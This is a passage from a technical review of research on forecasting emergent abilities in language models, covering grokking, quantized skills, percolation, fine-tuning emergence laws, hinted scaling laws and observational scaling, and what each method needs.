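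These are jumps during one training run, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues wrote about differences between finished models of different sizes, so both accounts can be right. The jump in the repetition task came at a different time for each seed, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Suppose ten runs each go suddenly from 0% to 100%, each at a different time. Their average rises in steps of ten percentage points, and with a thousand runs it would look smooth. Averaging over many questions has the same effect if a model learns each one suddenly. A forecaster could extend such an average with some success and still be unable to predict when a particular run will learn a particular task or question.

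## Explanations of thresholds in learning and what each allows one to forecast

Changing the scoring rule does not remove every jump, and researchers have proposed several explanations for those that remain. An explanation helps a forecaster only if it points to something measurable before the jump, such as a count in the training text or a score on a simpler task. Much of the direct evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data.

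### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and a larger network can hold more of them.

They assume that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share p_k of predictions, where

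p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is a positive constant. A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever the text calls for one of the others. Adding up the shares of all the missing quanta gives

loss = floor + c × n^(−α)

where c is another constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the loss follows a power law in size. Each quantum still arrives all at once. With α = 0.083, learning the thousandth one would lower the avoidable part of the loss by less than 0.01%, which nobody would notice on a graph.

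Michaud and colleagues first tested this in a toy setting of 500 puzzles, built to have the right structure. In each puzzle, the network has to say whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit string is odd or even. The positions differ between puzzles, and some puzzles come up far more often than others. Small networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell along a power law. Sudden learning and smooth loss are therefore compatible, though the experiment can't show whether natural language has the same structure.

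The evidence from language is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, each learned at a different size. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain any gradual curve as a series of small steps. They admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run of each size.

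"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that models learn, in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters affected each prediction. In one group, the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups, ranked from largest to smallest, fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 that the theory predicts from the loss. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the measurement is consistent with values of α, which is this exponent minus 1, from 0.04 to 0.44.

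To use the theory, a forecaster would have to estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text. Suppose one skill appears at a known network size and another helps a tenth as often. With α = 0.083, the rarer skill comes 8.4 times as far down the list, so it should need a network 8.4 times as large.

Thresholds are easiest to test for facts because people can count facts. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with M parameters learned a fact only if the fact's frequency exceeded a threshold proportional to M^(−(α+1)), the power law that the quantisation model implies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models learned almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a model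 can lower its loss more by using its parameters for other text. They also confirmed the power law for Wikipedia facts in several families of open models, so the evidence for it does not come only from artificial data.

A skill such as carrying digits is much harder to count. It may help with prices and accounts as well as written sums, and a model may need to learn other skills first. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia's outputs with how often related phrases occurred together in its training text. The relationship grew stronger with model size on TriviaQA but weaker on GSM8K's mathematics problems. Counting phrases therefore seems a better guide to recall than to reasoning.

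*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, small models should already show slight progress on skills they have not mastered, and forecasters could extrapolate from that progress.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Suppose a task requires four skills, and a model applies each one correctly with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The model succeeds about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If the probability for each skill rises to 0.9, the model succeeds about 66% of the time.

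Success rates multiply across the skills a task requires, as they do across the parts of an answer under exact-match scoring. A tester can remove the effect of exact-match scoring by giving credit for each part of the answer. This doesn't work for a question like "What is the second letter of the capital of the country that hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics?", because the answer is a single letter. The model has to identify the host, recall its capital, spell the name and pick out a letter, and the tester would have to examine these four skills separately.

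In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small image generators to draw shapes that were circles or triangles, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations. The generators learned these first, then combinations that differed from the closest training images in one respect, and finally a small blue triangle, which differed from all the training images in at least two. The ability to draw the small blue triangle appeared suddenly, around the 40th pass through the data.

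This evidence partly overlaps with the scoring effect. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right, whereas an additive score rose smoothly. Their separate measurements show that the generator could not reliably change the colour until late in training, so the jump in the multiplied score may have come mainly from learning this last skill. They got partly similar results with photographs of faces, although one combination appeared earlier than expected.

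They also describe a simple mathematical model in which a network has a probability p of learning each missing skill at every training step and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1%, the chance of having every skill a task needs passes 50% at step 69 for one skill, step 183 for four and step 315 for sixteen. A forecaster who knew p and the number of skills, n, could estimate when the whole task would become possible. But in Okawa and colleagues' experiments, having the separate skills was not always enough. When they trained a generator on a different set of four combinations, it drew small triangles even when it was told to draw circles, and fine-tuning did not reliably correct this.

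Arora and Goyal (2023) give a mathematical account in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* and report no experiments of their own. They treat text as a large collection of passages, each requiring a random group of skills. They take scaling laws for loss as given and assume that errors on comprehension questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss.

The avoidable part of the loss can change a lot while the total changes little. Under the scaling law they use, a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens has a loss of 2.05, of which 1.61 is unavoidable. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the loss falls by only 11%, to 1.83, but the avoidable part halves, from 0.44 to 0.22.

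Arora and Goyal prove that each such halving guarantees the same competence on pairs of skills as was previously guaranteed on single skills. Another halving extends this to groups of four. Each halving requires about a hundred times the compute, since both model size and data grow tenfold. They consider "slow emergence" a more accurate term than "emergence".

With this theory, a forecaster can use today's scores on single skills to estimate a minimum for later scores on combinations of skills. The theory applies to most skills or combinations, but not necessarily to any particular one. It also assumes that the text mixes skills at random, and Arora and Goyal say they cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within a specialised area such as mathematics. Someone forecasting a specific task would still have to divide it into the right skills, test models of several sizes on each one, and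 check that the models can combine them.

### Percolation in an artificial language

Several tasks may also improve together because they depend on the same structure. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its definition of emergence, which requires a sudden improvement on one task, simultaneous improvements on others, and evidence that the model has just learned a structure those tasks depend on.

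One test of the idea used a toy setting, an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned from sentences in this language and performed simple reasoning tasks on them. Their performance on these tasks began to improve suddenly once they had learned the grammar and the rules. The training data rarely repeated a sentence, so the models could not first have memorised a fixed set of examples.

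Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory to explain when the improvement comes. This theory studies when scattered links join into one large network. They represent each entity and property as a dot, with a line between two dots if the training text has shown them together. At first the dots form only small, separate clusters. As more lines appear, most dots suddenly join a single cluster. A model could then, in principle, use chains of observed pairs to infer which other pairs the language allows.

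The general mathematics gives a threshold for random lines. With E entities, K properties and a probability q that any given pair is linked, each entity has about q × K lines and each property about q × E. Following a line from an entity to a property and then on to other entities multiplies the number of dots reached by about q² × E × K. A large cluster can form once this number exceeds 1, which happens when the text has shown about

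√(E × K)

different pairs. With 1,000 entities and 4,000 properties, the threshold is 2,000 pairs out of 4 million. With four times as many properties, it doubles to 4,000.

Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the point of emergence shifts when they change the structure of their artificial language. This is stronger evidence for the model than fitting a curve to a jump that has already happened. To use the approach elsewhere, a forecaster would need to know which structure the tasks share, how many elements it has, and how quickly the training text reveals the links between them. The researchers chose all of this when they designed their language, but nobody has such a description of the structure behind legal reasoning or programming.

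Their definition does suggest a more modest method. If several tasks improve together in one training run, researchers can look for what the tasks have in common and design a test for it. In a separate run, that test could then indicate when the same tasks will improve.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a looser comparison with physics. It describes a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. At one point in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words, although the loss showed no clear transition. This is another toy result, and it may partly reflect the scoring, which counts a word as correct only if every character is right. The study describes the transition after it happened and does not predict it.

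### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between memorising and generalising. A network gets all its training examples right but fails on new ones. Then, after much more training on the same data, it starts to get the new ones right too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through the same pairs many times. The model soon added these pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

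Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network added. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, combines the two angles, and compares the result with each possible answer. On a single circle, some wrong answers lie at nearly the same angle as the correct one, so the network uses five circles with the numbers spaced differently on each. Only the correct answer fits well on all five. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five patterns, but improved slightly when they removed all the others.

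This explanation led to two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five patterns remain, and it indicates how well the general method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss without the five patterns, and it indicates how much the network relies on them. Both changed continuously before the network began to generalise.

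Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the network's weights during training, then removed the remaining memorisation. Accuracy rose suddenly during this last stage, when the general method was already in place.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a related theory from Varma and colleagues (2023) explains grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. They used the theory to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on less data, and they then confirmed the prediction. Other researchers have proposed a critical size for the training set. For tasks of this kind, a forecaster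 could therefore measure the amount of data relative to that critical size.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed grokking in only a limited number of classification tasks, though not only in transformers. Large language models also train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network trained on the same pairs thousands of times.

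### Looking for progress without knowing the solution

Nanda and colleagues could calculate their measures only after studying the finished network. They then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints, which is how researchers usually use progress measures, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The early signal was therefore present during training, but nobody watching the first run would have known how to measure it.

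The measures could still help with later runs. Someone who knows the method for modular addition could check whether it is starting to form in a new network. This would work only for abilities that researchers have already seen and explained, because an ability that no model has yet shown offers no finished mechanism to study.

Theory can sometimes supply a progress measure without anyone having to decode a trained network. Barak and colleagues (2022), who introduced progress measures, studied the same kind of odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used. According to Nanda and colleagues, Barak's group proved that training would strengthen a certain mechanism and used this to define a measure. This approach requires a task simple enough for a proof.

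Clauw and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) bases its measures on information theory rather than on an algorithm decoded from the network. Researchers can calculate mutual information between parts of a network without knowing what the parts do. If such a measure changed reliably before generalisation, they could use it to anticipate an unfamiliar ability. They probably could not tell from it what the ability would be, and mutual information is difficult to estimate from few samples.

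Berti and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Li and colleagues tried something similar on a much larger model, OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The model kept improving on mathematics, coding and other tests after its training loss had levelled off, and this delay occurred at different times for different kinds of data. Meanwhile, the routes that different texts took through the model became more alike. Li and colleagues' measures of this change had correlations with test accuracy above 0.97 in absolute value, and could be calculated without test questions.

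This is the best evidence so far that researchers can follow hidden progress without knowing the solution. But two quantities that both change steadily during training will be strongly correlated even if neither predicts the other's later values. Forecasting would require using the routes at one checkpoint to predict accuracy at a later one, preferably in a run that was not used to choose the measure.

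### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A score can also stay flat as models grow because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted benchmark questions by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and later rose. On easy questions, it rose, fell for a while, and then improved steadily. The invented figures below show how these two trends can produce a jump on a test that is half easy and half hard.

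| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Second | 36% | 18% | 27% |
| Third | 31% | 23% | 27% |
| Largest | 50% | 28% | 39% |

The overall score stays flat across the first three models even though performance on the underlying questions changes. In Wu and Lo's results, the overall score begins to climb when performance on the easy questions starts to improve again.

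The fall in performance on hard questions is fairly easy to explain. A weak model guesses, a somewhat better one may prefer a wrong option that looks plausible, and a stronger one may see why that option is wrong. Something like this could also explain the Hindsight Neglect task, where accuracy fell with size until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A model could learn the simple rule of judging a bet by its outcome before it learns to judge by the odds. The temporary fall on easy questions is harder to explain, and sorting questions by difficulty describes it without giving a cause.

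The finding leads directly to Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich. It needs only the results on each question from a series of smaller models. The forecaster groups the questions by difficulty, fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, and combines the two forecasts. According to Berti and colleagues, on MMLU, arithmetic and a Persian question-answering test, this was more accurate than fitting an S-shaped curve to the overall score.

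These results come from real language models and standard tests, unlike most work on percolation and grokking. Berti and colleagues point out that the difficulty levels and thresholds depend on results already collected, which may make the method less reliable on new tasks. The fitted curves are polynomials, which can turn sharply outside the range of the data. Cancellation also can't explain GPT-3's flat start on three-digit sums. The smaller models scored less than 1%, so their performance on some sums couldn't have fallen enough to hide an improvement on others.

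### In-context learning as the only new ability

In-context learning means learning a task from worked examples in the prompt, as few-shot tests require. Most reports of emergent abilities come from such tests. Lu and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and one on the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that functional emergent abilities, such as reasoning, depend on in-context learning.

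If in-context learning explains many jumps, as one study proposes, forecasting becomes simpler, because a developer could track that one ability on small artificial tasks instead of extending a separate curve for each benchmark. But in-context learning can't explain every threshold by itself. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit sums right but stayed at chance on Word in Context, so something about the tasks must account for the difference. A low score without examples is also ambiguous, because the model may have the skill but fail to understand what kind of answer the tester wants. Berti and colleagues add that much stronger models have appeared since that study.

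Later experiments support a narrower version of the claim. Elhady and colleagues (2025) continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version trained only on the new language, while another trained on a mix that included 20% English. The two versions ended up about equally good at predicting text in the new language, but their benchmark scores differed by up to seven percentage points. To find out why, Elhady and colleagues tested the models on seven tasks with no natural language in them, such as finding the largest number in a list. The models had to infer each task from examples. The version trained without English lost nearly all of its in-context learning ability within the first 2,000 training steps, well before the difference in benchmark scores became clear.

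A test of in-context learning therefore gave an earlier warning than the benchmarks and revealed something that the loss did not show. But the model in this experiment was losing an ability it already had, so the result does not establish that the same test would reveal new abilities before they appear.

The forecaster would also need to know when in-context learning will develop. In a simplified mathematical setting, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that a network stays on a plateau until it learns to attend to the few relevant tokens in a long input. Longer inputs lengthen the plateau, and repeating the relevant information shortens it. In a small recall task, repetition made learning two to four times as fast. A forecaster could in principle measure input length and repetition in the training data, but nobody has used them to predict when in-context learning will start in a frontier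 model.

In-context learning does not always last, either. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Singh and colleagues (2025) on two-layer transformers, where it appeared during training but later gave way to a strategy that relied more on information stored in the weights. In such a case, a forecaster could correctly predict when the ability would appear and still be wrong about whether the finished model has it.

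## Signs of an ability before the benchmark score moves

When every model in a series scores at chance on a test, a forecaster has no trend to extend unless a finer method such as PassUntil reveals one. Researchers have also looked for other signs by training small models on the task, showing them part of the solution, or studying what other developers' models can do.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

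A model that fails a test after seeing five examples in its prompt may do much better after fine-tuning on a few thousand. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this improvement in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to estimate when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning. They worked with OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and treated checkpoints from the training runs as separate models. They compared models by loss because models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

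They describe the score on a task as flat until the loss falls to a threshold E, then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

B is the score of a model without the ability and A is the slope. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, began to improve. More fine-tuning examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with what they call an emergence law:

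E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. To forecast the threshold for an ordinary few-shot test, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt. Suppose k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.80, which are invented values, and the logarithms are natural. The threshold is a loss of 2.16 with 5,000 examples, 1.99 with 500 and 1.81 with five. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the thresholds for 5,000 and 500 examples, but would have to extrapolate the threshold for five.

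To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the law only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which scored close to chance, and used the larger models to find the true threshold. The table shows how far the forecast threshold was from the true one, and how far ahead the method still worked when they removed the most advanced checkpoints from the fit.

| Benchmark | Task | Error in the threshold loss | Compute ahead |
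|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

They counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 0.1, which is fairly generous. In a separate trial with Meta's Llama 2, they estimated that lowering the loss by 0.15 would take a model 4.6 times as large, so an error of 0.1 could mean a factor of two or more in model size.

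The fits also depended heavily on which data were included. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the forecast useless. Snell and colleagues had drawn two random samples of fine-tuning data at each size. When they used only one, the error on the same benchmark was 0.035 or 1.557, depending on which they kept. The smallest sets of fine-tuning data often mattered most because they are closest to the few-shot case. Without the three smallest, the error on CoLA rose to 1.513, though the forecasts for MMLU and GSM8K remained accurate.

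The Llama 2 trial used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. The law put the threshold at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval, from 225 to 830 billion. Snell and colleagues could not check this forecast.

They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that would otherwise need a larger model, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. On MMLU, the threshold moved when they updated the model's weights, even in a very restricted way, but hardly moved when they trained only an artificial prefix to the prompt. They also warn that fine-tuning on a single task may not work for agents, which have to combine many skills. The law forecasts only where improvement begins, so a developer still wouldn't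 know how good a larger model will be.

### Showing the model part of a solution

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model as it is and make the test easier. A hint level H sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the ordinary test. They tried three kinds of help:

- With truncation, the prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
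- With masking, the prompt includes the whole solution but hides a random share of the words. At H = 0.3, the model sees 30% of them.
- With logit mixing, a stronger model (the teacher) helps to choose every token. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token before turning these scores into probabilities. The researchers add H times the teacher's logits to the model's own.

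For truncation and masking, they first removed the final answer from the solution so that the model could not simply copy it.

Hinted scores rose smoothly with H, even for models that got almost nothing right without help. One test case was Delphi, an open series of language models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, Delphi models score near zero on GSM8K until training reaches about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%.

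More help had much the same effect as a larger model, so they fitted one formula to both:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃))

Here C is compute and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the usual S-shaped curve. F is the score the weakest models stay at, B and A are the ends of the curve, and the βs are constants. For model families that differ mainly in size, the number of parameters replaces compute. Entering a large model's compute and setting H to zero gives a forecast of its score on the ordinary test.

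The formula implies that a given increase in help has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 6, for example, raising H by 0.25 has the same effect as using ten times the compute. With these values, if a model trained with 10²⁰ operations scored 26% at H = 0.75, a model trained with 10²³ should score 26% with no help.

Logit mixing gave the longest accurate forecast. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of the largest model, which had a thousand times that compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only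 to 12 points.

The hinted forecast had an average error of 3.3 points across nine different selections of small models. These results depend on averaging over three random seeds at every compute budget except the largest. With one seed per budget, the average error was 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking don't need a teacher. The researchers averaged the forecasts from the two and tested them on Delphi and several families of Qwen and Gemma models, using GSM8K, competition mathematics and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for curves fitted to ordinary scores. Much of this accuracy came from averaging, at least for Delphi. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the models in the fit, forecasts from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high. These errors may not offset each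 other on another test.

The two-step method predicts loss from compute, then score from loss. When researchers fitted both steps to the small Delphi models, the method forecast a score near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. They then used eleven stronger models from outside the series to fit the curve from loss to score. This corrected the curve, but small errors in the forecast loss still caused large errors in the score. A developer training the most capable model in the world would also have no stronger models to use for the fit.

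A hint is useful for forecasting only if it distinguishes between models that all fail without it. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues simulated a test that gives the model the correct answer with probability H. All models that score zero without help then have the same hinted scores, and they prove that such hints can't improve a forecast. A partial solution, however, can distinguish between models with the same unaided score. Of the two models described earlier that each got 1% of their sums right, the one that had nearly learned to carry could probably finish a partly worked sum, while the one that was guessing could not.

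Hints can also distinguish finished models that an ordinary test can barely separate. For seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of the competition problems, one answer per problem with a truncated solution as a hint ranked them about as well as five answers without hints.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a correct worked solution to every question. For the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam, models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions, so the method forecast abilities that stronger models already had. For an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions.

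### Base models and the agents made from them

Developers usually use post-training to turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a coding agent. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict which base models would make good agents. Their main target was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent tries to fix a problem in a real software project and the result is checked by running tests. Five of the six base models they tested fixed none of the problems. The sixth, from the Qwen3.5 series, fixed 20.2% of them, but its post-trained version ranked fourth of the six.

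Yu and colleagues started from records of successful repairs by much stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. A program replayed each record and ran the project's tests to find the first change to the code that made them pass. They call this the decisive step. They then gave a base model everything that came before this step and measured three things:

1. how much probability the base model gives to the stronger model's next action;
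2. whether it can pick that action out of four options when the other three fail the tests;
3. whether any of its own attempts to continue from that point passes the tests.

They compared these measures with the scores of ten post-trained models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. With repair records from a separate coding benchmark, the correlations were 0.964 for the probability, 0.867 for the multiple-choice question and 0.951 for the model's own attempts. Base models' scores on HumanEval's short coding problems correlated at −0.394 with the later results.

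This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only ten models and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error. The post-trained scores also ranged from 39% to 81%, a spread wide enough that many measures of general quality would put the models in roughly the right order.

Their own check of APTBench, an older test for base models, supports this suspicion. They judged that 43% of the multiple-choice questions in its software section had no single correct answer, yet the section's average correlated at 0.879 with the later results. One APTBench measure, based on word overlap in Chinese-language research tasks, reached a correlation of 0.988. The results therefore support using the three measures as a guide, but are weaker evidence that the decisive step reveals something special.

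Different companies had also post-trained the ten models in different ways, so Yu and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving three base models the same further training. The resulting agents scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. All three measures had ranked them in that order when the repair records came from one benchmark, but some measures matched the order less closely with other sets of records.

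Their method predicts in the strict sense, since it uses information about the particular model. But the base model must already exist, so the method can save a developer the cost of post-training but not of the main training run. It also predicts only an order, not what score an agent will get or how large a model has to be. A developer could perhaps forecast agents' scores at larger scale by using part of a successful record as a hint, which van Adrichem and colleagues suggest but have not tried.

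### Learning from other developers' models

Some developers get far more ability out of the same compute than others, for instance because they have better data, so a forecaster can't simply plot the scores of the hundreds of public models against compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) deals with this by placing the models on a few common capability axes.

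"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three sums accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second gives extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

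With a single axis S, the method uses two formulas:

S = θ × log C + ν

score on a new task = σ(β × S + α)

The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability, while β and α are the same for every family. Suppose one family reaches a certain value of S with 10²² operations and another needs 10²³. Their scores on the new task lie on two separate curves when plotted against compute but on a single curve when plotted against S, so the forecaster can fit that curve to all the models together.

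Ruan and colleagues report that on these axes, several abilities usually described as emergent follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could forecast from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also forecast how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's compute is secret, but its position on the axes can be calculated from its ordinary benchmark scores. For a model that nobody has trained yet, a forecaster would have to estimate θ and ν from smaller models of the same family.

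The method works on abilities that look absent in any one model family but have begun to show in some public models. It does not help if every available model scores exactly at chance on the new task, because β and α cannot be estimated from those scores.

Of the methods here, those that use public models come closest to anticipating an outcome from other realisations. In Ball and colleagues' terms, they treat each public model as one realisation from an ensemble of models built with current methods. The models in this ensemble vary much more than runs that differ only in their random seed. Ruan and colleagues also do some prediction when they use a model's own scores on other benchmarks.

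*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses only pretraining compute to estimate how well the best post-trained models can do. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute that 98% of models should fall below. For example, it estimates that models trained with 10²⁴ operations can reach about 54% on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

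To see whether the boundary holds for later models, they divided thousands of models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, then fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. If the boundary held, about 2% of the new models would exceed it. On four of the benchmarks, the actual share never exceeded about 4%. Too many new models exceeded the boundary on the mathematics test and, to a lesser extent, on an instruction-following test.

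The comparison between periods covered only the range of compute they shared, so it tested later models but not larger ones. The test was also lenient, since even a boundary that ignored compute and used a single score for each benchmark missed the intended share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

### When a new training method breaks the pattern

The mathematics results show how badly predictions can fail when training methods change. Using a wider set of models, released up to March 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimated how the boundary moved over time for models with 13 billion parameters. It rose from 3% to 94% on the competition mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Later models of this size may have trained on more text, so extra compute could explain part of the rise. Even so, a prediction based on the early models would have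 greatly underestimated the later mathematics scores.

Post-training probably contributed to the difference. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks. Post-training therefore had more room to raise scores on those two, where the boundary moved most.

If a new kind of training or a new design raises scores at the same compute, too many new models will exceed the old boundary, and Zhang and colleagues recommend refitting the boundary when this happens. Refitting is a sensible way to keep it up to date, but a forecaster can detect the shift only after somebody has trained and tested models built in the new way.

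Capability axes make a forecast somewhat less likely to fail when a new method appears. If the method raises a model's scores on both the standard benchmarks and the target task, the model moves along the axes and the old curve may still fit. The forecast fails if the method improves only one of them.

The axes may also be less stable than they first appeared. Ruan and colleagues found that all three generally rose with compute within a family of base models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, three axes again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute.

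### What each method needs

For every one of these methods, someone must already have named the ability and written a test for it. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | Material for the task | Access to the models | Other models | Range of the forecasts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of training examples | Weights, at several points in training | None | About 2 to 4 times the compute |
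| Hints | A correct worked solution to every question | The prompt, or token scores at every step if there is a teacher | Sometimes a stronger teacher | Up to about 5,600 times the compute, with a teacher |
| Decisive steps | Records of successful repairs, and tests for checking code | Token probabilities or sampled answers | Stronger agents to make the records | From a base model to the agent made from it |
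| Capability axes | Test questions | Benchmark scores | At least 10 to 20 varied models | From models weaker than GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| Compute boundary | Test questions | The amount of compute | Thousands of models with known scores | The next few months, at similar compute |

An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's models could use truncation or masking, or place the models on the capability axes. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a company that offers fine-tuning for models at several stages of training. If the ability is dangerous, a developer may not want to assemble the training examples needed for fine-tuning or the worked solutions needed for hints.

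It is also unclear how often the methods would raise a false alarm by forecasting success when the larger model still fails. Snell and colleagues tested fine-tuning on four benchmarks where larger models had already risen above chance. The main hinting results leave out families in which every model scored zero, because forecasting another zero seemed trivial. But a forecaster who doesn't yet know the larger model's score can't leave those cases out, and would need to know the false-alarm rate with them included.

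## Untested abilities and the forecasting record for frontier models

Forecasters need test scores for an ability before they can extend its trend. As CSET notes, we can't predict capabilities we didn't think to measure. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding results because it already had the coding problems, but Kim's barrier, the lack of a concept for the ability, still applies to any ability nobody has thought of.

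### Abilities that nobody had asked about

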